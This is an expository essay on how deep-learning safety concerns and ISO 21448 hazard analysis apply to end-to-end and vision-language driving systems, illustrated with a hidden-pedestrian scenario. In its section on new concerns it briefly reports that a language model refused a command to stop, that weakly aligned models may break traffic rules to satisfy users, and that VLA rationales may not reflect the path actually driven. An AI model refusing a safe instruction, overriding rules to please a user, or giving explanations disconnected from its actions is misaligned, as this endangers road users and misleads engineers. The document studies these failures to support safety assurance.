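# Deep-Learning Safety Concerns in End-to-End and Foundation-Model Driving Systems

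## How learned driving systems are built and how their safety is argued

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. Nearly every current system relies on deep neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of driving data instead of following rules written by engineers. They can handle situations that no engineer anticipated, but their safety is hard to demonstrate because a network can run exactly as built, on fault-free hardware, and still miss a pedestrian.

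*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of such failures into fourteen "safety concerns". Four engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch wrote it for perception networks, which turn sensor data into a description of the road, including lanes and cyclists. Engineers can check this description against what was really there. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that by 2024 and 2025, networks that instead learn the whole task, from sensor input to driving action, had begun to outperform chains of separate programs. Some developers also give part of the task to large language models that accept images as well as text.

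The industry calls the newer systems end-to-end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term describes how a system is trained. During training, the error in the final driving action flows back through every part of the system and adjusts it. The system may still have distinct parts with readable outputs, though how much an engineer can read varies a lot between designs.

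### One scene, four designs

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign, and a pedestrian steps into the road from behind a parked van. In a *modular stack*, separately built programs handle the scene in turn. Perception uses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to produce a list of objects, including the pedestrian's position and speed, the stop sign and the lane edges. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. The planner works out a path along which the car slows and stops, and the controller converts that path into brake and steering commands. Engineers can read what each program passes to the next, so if the car fails to stop, they can use the log to find which program went wrong first.

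This design loses any information that the record has no field for. In early systems, a programmer decided what to store about each object, which for a vehicle might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A pedestrian's glance toward the car would not have been recorded. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, add that errors accumulate from one program to the next, and that developers tune each program for its own score rather than for how well the whole system drives.

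UniAD is the best-known early example of a *jointly trained modular system*. It keeps named parts for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy forecasting and planning, but connects them with queries, which are lists of learned numbers, instead of object records. One query tracks a pedestrian from frame to frame, using a bird's-eye-view feature map that the network computes from the camera images. Another represents the car itself. The forecasting part lets these two queries interact. The planner then combines the car's query with the navigation command (such as "turn left"), consults the feature map again and produces waypoints, the points the car should pass through.

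An engineer can still read a good deal here, because the parts also decode their queries into tracks, map elements, forecasts and a grid of the patches of road that other road users will occupy. The planning network mostly bypasses these readable versions and works from the numbers underneath. The occupancy grid is the exception. Once the network has proposed a path $\hat\tau$, a conventional optimiser searches for the path $\tau$ with the lowest cost

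$$f(\tau,\hat\tau,\hat O)=\lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t).$$

The first term keeps the result near the proposal. The second grows as the path at time $t$ comes close to cells that the forecast $\hat O^t$ marks as occupied, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. The optimiser pushes the path away from the pedestrian only if the grid contains the pedestrian, but an engineer can find an omission afterwards. The stop sign is harder to check because UniAD's map categories are lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area. A sign can therefore affect the path only through the feature map, and no output shows whether it did.

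The third design is a *single network from pixels to control*. PilotNet, from 2016, mapped a front-camera image straight to a steering command. Later networks more often output a short path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that a controller can follow such a path and software can test it for collisions. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open model small enough to train in under a day on one eight-processor machine. In one simulator, it outperformed Nvidia's Alpamayo model, which was trained much more heavily. The KE:SAI model's inputs are the current front-camera frame, the frame from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, a few target points along the route. An encoder compresses the images into 64 tokens, each a list of learned numbers, and a planner turns the tokens, speed and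 any target points into a path.

No token is designed to represent the pedestrian or the sign. In the first stage of training, extra decoders translate the tokens into a labelled bird's-eye map and boxes around objects, so this network is less opaque than PilotNet was. But the planner uses the tokens, not the map, so a correct map would not prove that the pedestrian in it influenced the path. If the car rolls past the stop sign, the engineer has the camera frames, the 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers, and the faulty path to work from.

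A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) produces sentences that people can read. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu et al., 2024), a Waymo research prototype, is a VLA built on Google's Gemini, a language model that accepts images. It takes camera video, a route instruction and the car's recent positions, and writes its answer one piece of text at a time, with each piece conditioned on the input and the text so far. The waypoints are also text, and EMMA writes a four-step rationale before them. It describes the scene, lists critical objects with coordinates ("pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]"), describes what those objects are doing, and names a driving decision, such as keeping the current low speed.

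This looks useful for the pedestrian by the stop sign, since the log would hold an explanation in plain English, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the rationales that EMMA trained on came from automatic tools: other models picked out the critical objects, Gemini wrote the descriptions, and a simple algorithm derived the "decision" from the path the recorded car went on to take. Second, although training with rationales improved the planning, Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between writing the rationale before the path and writing it after. They saw this as a way to save time, since the car could produce the path first and skip the rest. The same finding means that a sensible rationale printed above a path is weak evidence that the path follows from it.

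Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current system, which its robotaxis use instead of EMMA itself. The system borrows from several of these designs. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned embeddings (lists of numbers, like UniAD's queries). A vision-language model (VLM) runs beside it and produces text and embeddings from camera images. A third network, the world decoder, takes in both streams and generates the car's path and predictions for other road users. Waymo trains all three networks end to end. A 2026 Waymo slide lists the decoder's inputs as objects and sensor embeddings from the encoder, and embeddings plus "semantics, rationales & text tokens" from the VLM.

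In the junction scene, the fast encoder mostly handles the pedestrian. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as "too slow for real-time control" and weak at judging space, and the company uses its own for unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gave another reason for not relying on one big model in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Even the best models hallucinate, he said, and a moving car cannot start over when that happens. In driving, hallucinating means describing something in the scene that the sensor data do not support. Waymo's engineers can check the encoder's object list against the real scene, but they cannot read the embeddings that accompany it. A correct list therefore helps them locate a fault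 but does not show what the decoder acted on. A separate layer tests each proposed path before the car follows it.

### Learning to drive

Most of these systems start with *imitation learning*, in which developers record people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the person did next. This is cheap because the recordings already contain the right answers, so nobody has to label them. The network also learns natural driving behaviour, such as smooth merging.

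It also has a well-known weakness. The recordings show competent drivers in ordinary positions, so a network that drifts slightly off course meets situations that its training hardly covered, errs a little more and drifts further. A network may also match the human for the wrong reason, which is a subtler problem, and KE:SAI describes two such shortcuts. A car's current speed usually predicts its next few seconds well, so a network that relies on it brakes too late when the car ahead slows. Target points lie on the route, so a network may steer toward them even when one lies off the road. To counter both shortcuts, KE:SAI withholds these inputs for part of training. Its network first learns perception alone, then learns driving with the speed added, and finally receives target points, each of which is dropped from a training example with 91% probability. About three quarters of the examples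 therefore contain none of the three points.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the network with a score instead of human examples. The network drives in a simulator, where a reward function adds points for behaviour such as keeping a safe distance and subtracts them for collisions, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The simulator can repeat the case of the pedestrian behind the van ten thousand times without putting anyone at risk. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this second phase can take a network past the human level that imitation aims for. Their argument is plausible as a description of what the training rewards, but whether the real car gets safer depends on how well the reward captures safe driving and how closely the simulator resembles a street. They list both as open difficulties.

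### Testing on recordings and in simulation

An *open-loop test* runs the network on recorded driving data and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. In the example, the driver saw the pedestrian and braked. The network's proposals don't change the next frame. The method is fast and uses real sensor data, but the score can be misleadingly high or low. If the recorded car is already slowing, a network can score well by extending the slowdown without using the image. A network that would have stopped two metres earlier than the human gets a worse score for doing so.

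In a *closed-loop test* the network's actions change what it receives next. If the network brakes late, the simulated pedestrian is suddenly close, and the test shows whether the network recovers. Guan and colleagues consider this stronger evidence about behaviour, but caution that it is evidence about a simulator. How good a planner looks depends heavily on the test. UniAD outperformed earlier systems on recorded data in 2023, but in the closed-loop results that *UniTeD* (2026) reports, UniAD scores 45.8 out of 100 for driving, against 87.3 for UniTeD, a newer jointly trained model. Three years of progress explain part of the gap, but 45.8 is still a low score for what had been a leading planner.

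### With and without a supervising driver

The same network can drive with or without human supervision. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, no one needs to watch or take over as long as the car stays inside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, weather and times of day. The marketing term "L2++" refers to cars that can complete a whole city trip by themselves but still require supervision, so they remain Level 2 legally and for safety purposes.

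A supervising driver is a check on everything the network does, including failures that no engineer foresaw. The driver can brake for the pedestrian at the junction even if the software fails to. But this check weakens with use, because a car that handles almost every trip gives its driver little reason to stay alert. Waymo argues that improving a Level 2 system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", because supervision hides the situations that reveal the system's faults. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells driverless rides and competes with companies that take this approach. Its point about evidence is still sound, because miles driven under supervision measure the combined performance of the car and driver.

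### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for parts that break. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses cars that cause harm when nothing has broken. The standard, which engineers call SOTIF, covers driver inattention at Level 2 as well as algorithms that misread the road.

Its central idea is a chain of cause and effect. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the scene, such as low sun behind a half-hidden pedestrian. It activates a *functional insufficiency*, which is a limitation in what engineers specified or in how well a component performs. In this example, the detector performs poorly on partly hidden people. The component then produces an *output insufficiency*, which is a wrong, missing or late output, such as an object list with no pedestrian. That may lead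 to *hazardous behaviour*, such as the vehicle not braking. Abrecht and colleagues use "safety concern" to mean the source of the functional insufficiency, which here might be training data with too few half-hidden pedestrians.

A wrong output does not always make the car unsafe. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring cars to stop for a different sign that also requires stopping. The output is wrong, but the car is safe. They also explain that engineers should trace a failure back to its source because the same failure can need different remedies. A network might miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a deliberately confusing patch in the scene, or because it never trained on that type of sign. The remedy for the first is training on such attacks, and the remedy for the second is a monitor that flags unfamiliar input.

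All of this goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that the car does not create unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD. Narrower claims support it, for instance that perception detects pedestrians early enough and that the planner brakes for every pedestrian on the list, and each is tested separately. Regulators now rely heavily on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to document a safety case. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and in-service monitoring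 than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

Both tools suit a car whose parts produce separate outputs. ISO 21448 has separate headings for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation before it covers the integrated system. With a single network, the first output that anyone can judge wrong may be the path itself, one step before the hazard, and there is no object list for testing the claim about detecting pedestrians. A VLA does produce an output in between, but it is prose. The text may place the pedestrian on the pavement while the path brakes correctly, or it may describe the pedestrian accurately while the path continues straight ahead. ISO's chain gives no obvious rule for which of these counts as the output insufficiency. It is therefore unclear how the chain, and the safety case that rests on it, should apply when the outputs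 between stages disappear or become free text.

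## Does the perception catalogue still apply? An item-by-item analysis

The fourteen safety concerns grew out of nine that Willers, Sudholt and colleagues listed in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). They argued that most papers on the subject stayed at a high level, so they described the problems of perception networks in technical detail. Abrecht and colleagues, who include two members of that team, revised the list after discussions with other safety engineers. They kept six concerns unchanged and split one, that training data are a poor approximation of the real world, into four. They broadened the two on unreliable confidence values and on performance measures that ignore safety. They also added one concern about side effects of the choices developers make while building a network, and another about gaps between what developers want,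 what they write down and what the trained network does.

The revised list has four groups. Three concerns come from the open world in which the car drives, four from data preparation, four from the characteristics of neural networks, and three from analysis and evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues consider the first and last groups relevant to any component of an automated driving system, which suggests that much of the list should still apply. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *What's Really Different with AI?* that uncertainty about the open world affects every automated driving system, however engineers build it, while problems with data sets and black-box models are specific to AI.

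Abrecht and colleagues state a much narrower scope. They cover perception tasks without a feedback loop and non-recurrent networks, which carry no memory from one input to the next. They assume supervised training, in which each example comes with a correct answer, but also include semi-supervised training, where only some examples have answers, and self-supervised training, where the answers come from the data themselves. They focus on networks with detailed outputs, such as a class for every pixel or a box around every object.

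Newer driving systems break most of these conditions. A network that chooses the car's path also influences what the camera records next. UniAD carries its queries from frame to frame, and reinforcement learning trains a network with a score instead of correct answers. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge this limit in one sentence near the end of their discussion, saying that end-to-end approaches require engineers to consider additional learning paradigms and challenges. They do not say how those challenges would affect the fourteen concerns.

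### The fourteen concerns, one by one

The verdicts in the table are therefore inferences from the published definitions, and Abrecht and colleagues did not make them. "Holds" means a concern applies to a learned planner much as written. "Changes meaning" means the underlying problem survives in another form. "Loses its object" would mean the new system contains nothing the concern could refer to.

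| Concern | In a perception network | Verdict | In end-to-end and foundation-model driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open world** | | | |
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Engineers cannot describe every relevant detail of the driving conditions | Holds | Streets are equally varied whatever software drives on them, as Nolte and colleagues argue |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | A finite data set misses parts of the world | Holds | The data must also cover manoeuvres and how scenes unfold, so the gap is wider |
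| Distributional shift over time | Streets, vehicles and sensors change after training | Holds | The network must recognise a new kind of scooter and also respond well to how people ride it |
| **Data preparation** | | | |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Test data overlap with training data and inflate the score | Holds | The effect is the same, but a carmaker may be unable to check a bought-in model for it |
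| Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong boxes or classes teach the network errors | Changes meaning | The label is what a human driver did, so label quality becomes driving quality |
| Susceptibility to biases | Detection may work less well for rare groups, such as wheelchair users | Holds | The same groups are still rare, and the network also copies drivers' habits |
| Domain mismatch | Training data come from other cameras, other regions or a simulator | Holds | This applies equally to driving recordings, and even more to images from the web |
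| **Network characteristics** | | | |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of training data, architecture and error measure have side effects | Holds | One training process balances more goals, so developers have more choices to justify |
| Uncertainty quantification | Confidence values are unreliable | Changes meaning | Several paths can be right, so divided probabilities need not indicate doubt |
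| Brittleness | Small input changes alter the output, and detections flicker between frames | Changes meaning | The path itself becomes unstable |
| Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot explain why the network reported an object | Changes meaning | Engineers may not know whether the object affected the path at all |
| **Analysis and evaluation** | | | |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The trained network differs from what developers wanted or wrote down | Holds | "Drive safely" is harder to specify than "detect pedestrians" |
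| Safety-agnostic evaluation | An average score gives a distant object the same weight as a nearby one | Changes meaning | An average path error gives a metre on an empty road the same weight as a metre toward a pedestrian |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | Tests contain too few rare scenes to show how the network responds | Holds | Rare scenes remain rare, and so do recordings of people handling them well |

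All fourteen concerns in the perception catalogue still apply, nine of them unchanged and five with a new meaning. Those five all refer to the network's output, which used to be a description of the road and is now a driving action. In a jointly trained modular system such as UniAD, which still produces tracks and maps, both the old and new versions of these five concerns apply.

The concern about label quality can cover very different problems in different systems. Abrecht and colleagues define labels broadly enough to include those generated by a sensor or an algorithm, so the recorded path of a human driver fits the definition. An annotator can spot a misplaced box by comparing it with the image, but nobody can identify in the same way that a driver braked a second later than ideal, because good drivers brake at different moments. EMMA's training rationales are also labels, and automatic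 tools produced them, so the older concern about wrong descriptions applies to them directly. The concern would apply least to a network that learned only by reinforcement, because it would have no labels, and the question of quality would apply to its reward function instead.

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data, such as a blurred figure at dusk, from uncertainty in the model, which reflects gaps in what the network has learned. A planner's confidence values can also be low because the car has more than one reasonable option. If it can either wait behind a parked van or pass it, a network may interpret the scene correctly and still assign some probability to each. A monitor that treated this split as uncertainty about the scene would slow the car unnecessarily. It would also accept a bad path if the network assigned it a high probability.

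For brittleness, the main difference between modular and single-network systems is where the error goes. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector that reports an object in some frames of a short video and misses it in others, although the scene barely changes. They point out that these inconsistent detections are hard for a downstream tracker or fusion component to handle. In a modular stack, engineers can design that component to keep tracking a pedestrian for a few frames after the last detection. In a single network without such a component, the same instability can make the network output a braking path in one frame and a path that continues in the next.

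Misalignment still applies. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two scenes that have similar areas of free road ahead of the car. One is a highway with congestion in the right lane. In the other, a school has just let out, a school bus is waiting, and children may step out between parked cars. A perception network that marks the free road correctly in both scenes has met its specification, but a safe car would use that road very differently in each. End-to-end training might help, because the recorded drivers presumably slowed down near the school. The developers would still lack a written requirement to test against and a guarantee that the network had learned to slow for children instead of, say, for large yellow vehicles.

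The evaluation concern applies poorly in its old form, since a system without an object list has no missed objects to weight by distance. But the underlying problem, that averages hide dangerous errors, applies just as well to planners. Guan and colleagues find that public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mostly of benchmark results. Developers add collision penalties or emergency braking and report better scores, but methods for formally proving that such a network stays within safe limits are much less developed.

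### Which concerns are new?

Several problems with the newer systems have no obvious place among the catalogue's fourteen entries. The usual candidates are feedback from the car's own actions, unreadable intermediate representations, hallucinated text, free-form instructions and pretraining data that the carmaker cannot trace. Slow inference is often listed with them, but the catalogue already covers it. In discussing evaluation, Abrecht and colleagues include the time a network takes on the car's own hardware as a property to test, because a late prediction can do the same harm as a false one. Timing tests show that large models increase this delay, but it is still the same kind of problem.

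Abrecht and colleagues leave out of scope the feedback from a network's driving decisions to its later inputs, and much of their reasoning depends on this exclusion. Standard testing assumes that training and test examples are independent samples from one fixed distribution. Imitation learning breaks this assumption when the network's errors take the car into situations that differ from its training data. An engineer could call this a domain mismatch, but a mismatch between two cameras is ordinarily fixed by collecting data from the second camera. Here, retraining the network changes its errors and so creates a somewhat different mismatch. Perception networks also receive images from wherever the planner has taken the car, but their labels stay valid there because the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't depend on the viewing angle. A recording of human driving, however, contains no correct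 action for a position that the driver never got into. Simulator tests can show how far the resulting errors compound.

Unreadable intermediate representations are the old concern of incomprehensibility on a larger scale. Abrecht and colleagues warn that an incomprehensible network leaves engineers with little more than statistical tests of a black box. This was tolerable for a pedestrian detector because engineers could at least run those tests on its detections. According to Ullrich and colleagues, fixed interfaces between components also let engineers assure one component separately and update it without assuring the whole system again, as long as the component meets its specification.

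Some of that benefit is lost even before the modules are combined into a single network. Ullrich and colleagues observe that prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other, because other drivers react to what the car does. The loop between the two programs can then lead to bad behaviour even when every value passed between them is permissible. A modular stack with many such loops already has some of this problem, and a monolithic network has more of it.

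Hallucination is harder to classify, partly because authors use the word for different things. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) uses it both for seeing an obstacle that does not exist and for missing a real one. Engineers already call these false positives and false negatives, and every object detector produces some. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a similarly broad view and classifies perception errors by their effect, whichever component caused them, so a phantom pedestrian from a VLM would count the same as one from an ordinary detector. In its simulations, the odds of an accident rose to about 8.5 times the baseline when the probability of a hallucination reached 50%, and errors that persisted longer did more harm.

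The catalogue, however, lists sources of failure rather than wrong outputs. Phantom pedestrians never had their own entry because they can result from brittleness, biased data or several other concerns. Language models could plausibly add a source that the list lacks. A model that learned to continue text in likely ways may describe a typical junction instead of the one in front of the camera. Data bias is the closest of the fourteen concerns, but it does not really cover a system that answers without relying on the image. Question-answering tests provide evidence on how often this happens.

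Specialists disagree about what causes hallucination. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, leaves open whether it is a technical problem, a problem of alignment with human intentions, or both, and notes that some researchers consider it inherent to how language models work. The disagreement matters in practice because Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to choose a remedy according to the source of the problem. For now, hallucinated text is best treated as a familiar kind of error that may have a new source.

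Free-form instructions are more plausibly a new concern, because a perception network has no input for what somebody wants. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that follows a passenger's instruction to reverse without properly checking what is behind it. They analysed SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator, in nine situations including intersections, overtaking and U-turns. From this analysis they built two safety-case templates, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

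The second template also matters for safety, because an unnecessary refusal can be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues tested this with Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model and converts the answer into a vehicle command. They spoke 30 commands to each of four general-purpose models, and one model refused an instruction to stop. They note that the experiment shows such failures exist but doesn't measure how often they would occur in daily driving. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a weakly aligned model breaks traffic rules to satisfy its user.

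The concern about misalignment of intention, specification and implementation compares the network's behaviour with the developers' intentions. A passenger adds a second set of intentions, which can change at any moment and which the developers may sometimes want the car to disregard. The two failures therefore deserve their own entry, but only for systems that accept open-ended requests. That entry hardly applies to a car whose only language input is "turn left" from its own navigation software.

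Untraceable pretraining data are a problem mainly because developers cannot inspect them. Abrecht and colleagues already list leakage, bias and domain mismatch, and they include pretraining among the choices developers need to justify. Their remedies assume that the developer knows what is in the data. For example, the makers of the Cityscapes driving data set prevented leakage by assigning each city to a single subset, so that no network would be trained and tested on the same streets. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model cannot verify a similar separation. Feakins and colleagues describe this as a break with the industry's practice of tracing a component's data from collection to testing.

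The lack of access also weakens a common safeguard suggested by Abrecht and colleagues, monitoring for unfamiliar input, because it requires some idea of what is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that a foundation model's training on scraped data may already have included the supposedly unfamiliar examples, which compromises its ability to detect them. It adds that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task, may make the detectors less robust. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls it impractical and insufficient to certify the general model first and add the driving part later.

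A carmaker can fix some of this by recording new drives after the supplier has finished training the model, keeping them private and testing on them. This should remove most direct leakage from the final score. It would reveal the model's existing biases only where the new drives happened to expose them.

### A general list that depended on checkable parts

There is a good case for simply extending the catalogue. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies a related list to a driverless regional train. Engineers select the concerns that matter for a given system, add any new ones and break each into specific requirements that the evidence either meets or does not. "Lack of robustness", for instance, becomes a requirement about performance in fog or heavy rain. The same procedure would let an engineer add a concern about passenger instructions.

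Older methods of safety analysis can be extended in the same way. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail. The paper places hallucinated obstacles under the method's standard guideword "incorrect value" and an outdated training set, with no examples of newer vehicles such as e-scooters, under "missing value", so neither needed a new category.

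The train example shows that a list of concerns developed for cars can be applied to trains, but not that a list developed for perception can be applied to planning. The network that Schnitzer and colleagues analysed performs a perception task, marking the pixels that belong to an object such as the railway track. Engineers can check its output by calculating the overlap with a correctly marked image.

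Pitale and colleagues identify the same difficulty, starting from classical safety analysis. They argue that such analysis relies on clear boundaries between components, failures that either happen or do not, and causes that an engineer can trace. Networks that store information as shifting patterns across many numbers have none of these. The researchers' adapted method therefore requires enough access to the system's architecture to follow an error from one part to another. A carmaker using an outside supplier's closed model may not have that access.

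*DriveSafe* (2026) classifies the risks of language-model driving assistants from scratch rather than adapting the older catalogue. It sorts failures by how a model goes wrong when asked about driving, and it includes social harms such as stereotyping as well as risks on the road. This makes sense for an assistant that answers questions, but for a system that controls the car, it would leave out much of what the older catalogue covers, such as streets that change over time and ageing sensors.

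It is better to keep the fourteen concerns and add to them, although they are now less useful. The catalogue still works almost unchanged as a checklist of what can go wrong. Engineers also used it to organise evidence. They would trace a concern to an insufficiency in one component, find the wrong output and test a remedy there. How far they can still do this depends on how many outputs the new system lets them check.

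*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) provides a way to test this distinction. It examines five weaknesses of perception networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. It rates the hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. It also considers how an attacker could exploit each weakness. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement instead of accident data, so the value of the assessment lies in its structure. The assessment assumes a modular stack in which the network receives camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planner.

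Replacing that stack with a single network does not remove the hazards. The car can still brake too late or collide with an unfamiliar object. The safety goals that Pavlitska and colleagues derive from these hazards carry over less well, though efficiency and robustness still apply. The efficiency goal sets a deadline for perception results, and engineers can set the same deadline for the planned path. They can test robustness by putting a deceptive sticker on a vehicle and measuring whether the path changes.

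For generalisation, the goal is to detect and classify objects reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Without an object list, engineers have to test for a safe path instead. This is weaker evidence, because a car may avoid a pedestrian it failed to detect only because it was already turning. For plausibility, the goal is to check for perception outputs that make no sense, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. A runtime checker can still reject a physically impossible path, such as a right-angle turn at highway speed. But a checker that receives only the path has no basis for rejecting hard braking for a nonexistent pedestrian, because the braking itself is physically possible.

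Of the items in the catalogue, explainability suffers most. Pavlitska and colleagues do not consider its absence directly hazardous, because it does harm mainly by concealing other failures. This is reasonable for a network whose mistakes show up in an object list. When the path is the only output, many failures that the list would have exposed are also concealed, and very little evidence remains for tracing perception failures.

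## Hazard analysis on paper: finding triggering conditions without module outputs

Before testing a driving system, engineers reason about what could go wrong from a description of the car and its roads. ISO 21448 splits this work between two clauses. Under clause 6, engineers identify which vehicle behaviour would be hazardous and how much harm it could do. Clause 7 requires them to find the functional insufficiencies that could cause this behaviour and the triggering conditions that could activate them, and to judge whether the car's response is acceptable. ISO (2022) calls a condition "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, so analysis on paper alone produces a list of potential triggering conditions.

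Clause 7 covers planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse by people under separate headings. An example in the standard shows why this separation helps. An automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is, for instance, poor classification. An analyst can record both only because somebody knows that the system misidentified the sign. If a single network brakes at the same spot, the log records the sign and the braking, but the cause might be the sign, a shadow on the road or braking behavior learned from drivers who slow down there.

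There is no reliable method for applying clause 7, even to a modular stack. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. End-to-end driving makes this unsolved task harder. The standard may also change, since ISO was reviewing the 2022 edition in 2026.

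The existing definitions can apply to a single network because they describe the chain from trigger to hazard at two levels. For an element of the car, such as a detector, the chain includes an output insufficiency. For the vehicle as a whole, a triggered insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour. An analyst without module outputs can therefore use the vehicle-level definition and still follow the standard.

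But this loses some information about how dangerous a weakness is. ISO distinguishes an insufficiency that causes hazardous behaviour by itself from one that does so only when combined with weaknesses in other elements. If a camera misses a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the car may still brake. When one network does the whole driving task, an analyst can't argue that another part would catch the error, unless the car has a separate runtime checker.

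### A hidden pedestrian in a modular stack

Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies, use a hypothetical case to show what an analyst can do in each design. A car is driving along a straight city street, past a row of parked vehicles beside its lane. A pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of them.

The analysis considers the car's behaviour before the software. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user, and the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow down in time. The hazardous event is a collision with that road user, so the safety goal is to prevent such collisions.

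Some invented numbers show what "too fast" could mean. Suppose one of the parked vehicles is a tall van, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind it becomes visible when the car is 10 metres away. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

$$d_{\text{stop}}(v)=0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{16}.$$

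This gives 19 metres at 50 km/h and 8.5 metres at 30 km/h, and the highest safe speed is about 33 km/h. A car that passes the van at 50 km/h is therefore driving hazardously before any pedestrian appears, even if nobody is there.

In a modular stack, the analyst can examine each module in turn. If the van hides the pedestrian completely, the detector has made no error, because the sensors cannot pick the pedestrian up. If the pedestrian's head is visible above a bonnet and the detector misses it, that is a performance insufficiency, which engineers can measure with images of partly hidden people. In either case, the prediction module has no pedestrian to forecast, so the planner receives an empty stretch of road and keeps its speed.

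Nolte and colleagues identify the functional insufficiency as the car's inability to correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This results from a gap in the specification, which omits that the street contains hidden areas and that people may be in them. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area.

They conclude from this that the car's internal model of its surroundings should include hidden areas, and that the list of driving skills it must demonstrate should include responding to hidden road users as well as visible ones. If learned components do the perceiving and deciding, their training data must contain labelled hidden areas. In a modular stack, engineers can check these remedies separately. They can see whether the model of the street marks the space behind the van as unknown, then give the planner a correctly marked street and see whether it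 slows to 33 km/h. If the finished car still passes the van at 50 km/h, they can tell from the log whether the street model or the planner failed.

### The same pedestrian and a single network

Nolte and colleagues don't work out the case for a network whose only output is a path, but the steps of their analysis up to the safety goal apply to it unchanged, because none of them refers to software. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. When identifying hazards, they deliberately ignore whether a behaviour would come from a missing requirement, a weak sensor or a software bug. They also leave out scene details that affect only the causes of a behaviour, which keeps the number of scenes manageable.

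The difficulty starts at clause 7. The best available description of the insufficiency, that the network doesn't slow down enough beside spaces its sensors cannot cover, only restates the hazardous behaviour. Several causes are possible. The network may not encode the van in a useful way, or it may encode the van well without having learned that people step out from behind one. It may also be imitating its training drivers faithfully. Many people pass parked vans at more than 33 km/h, nearly always without an accident, so recordings of ordinary driving could teach the network the behaviour that the safety goal forbids.

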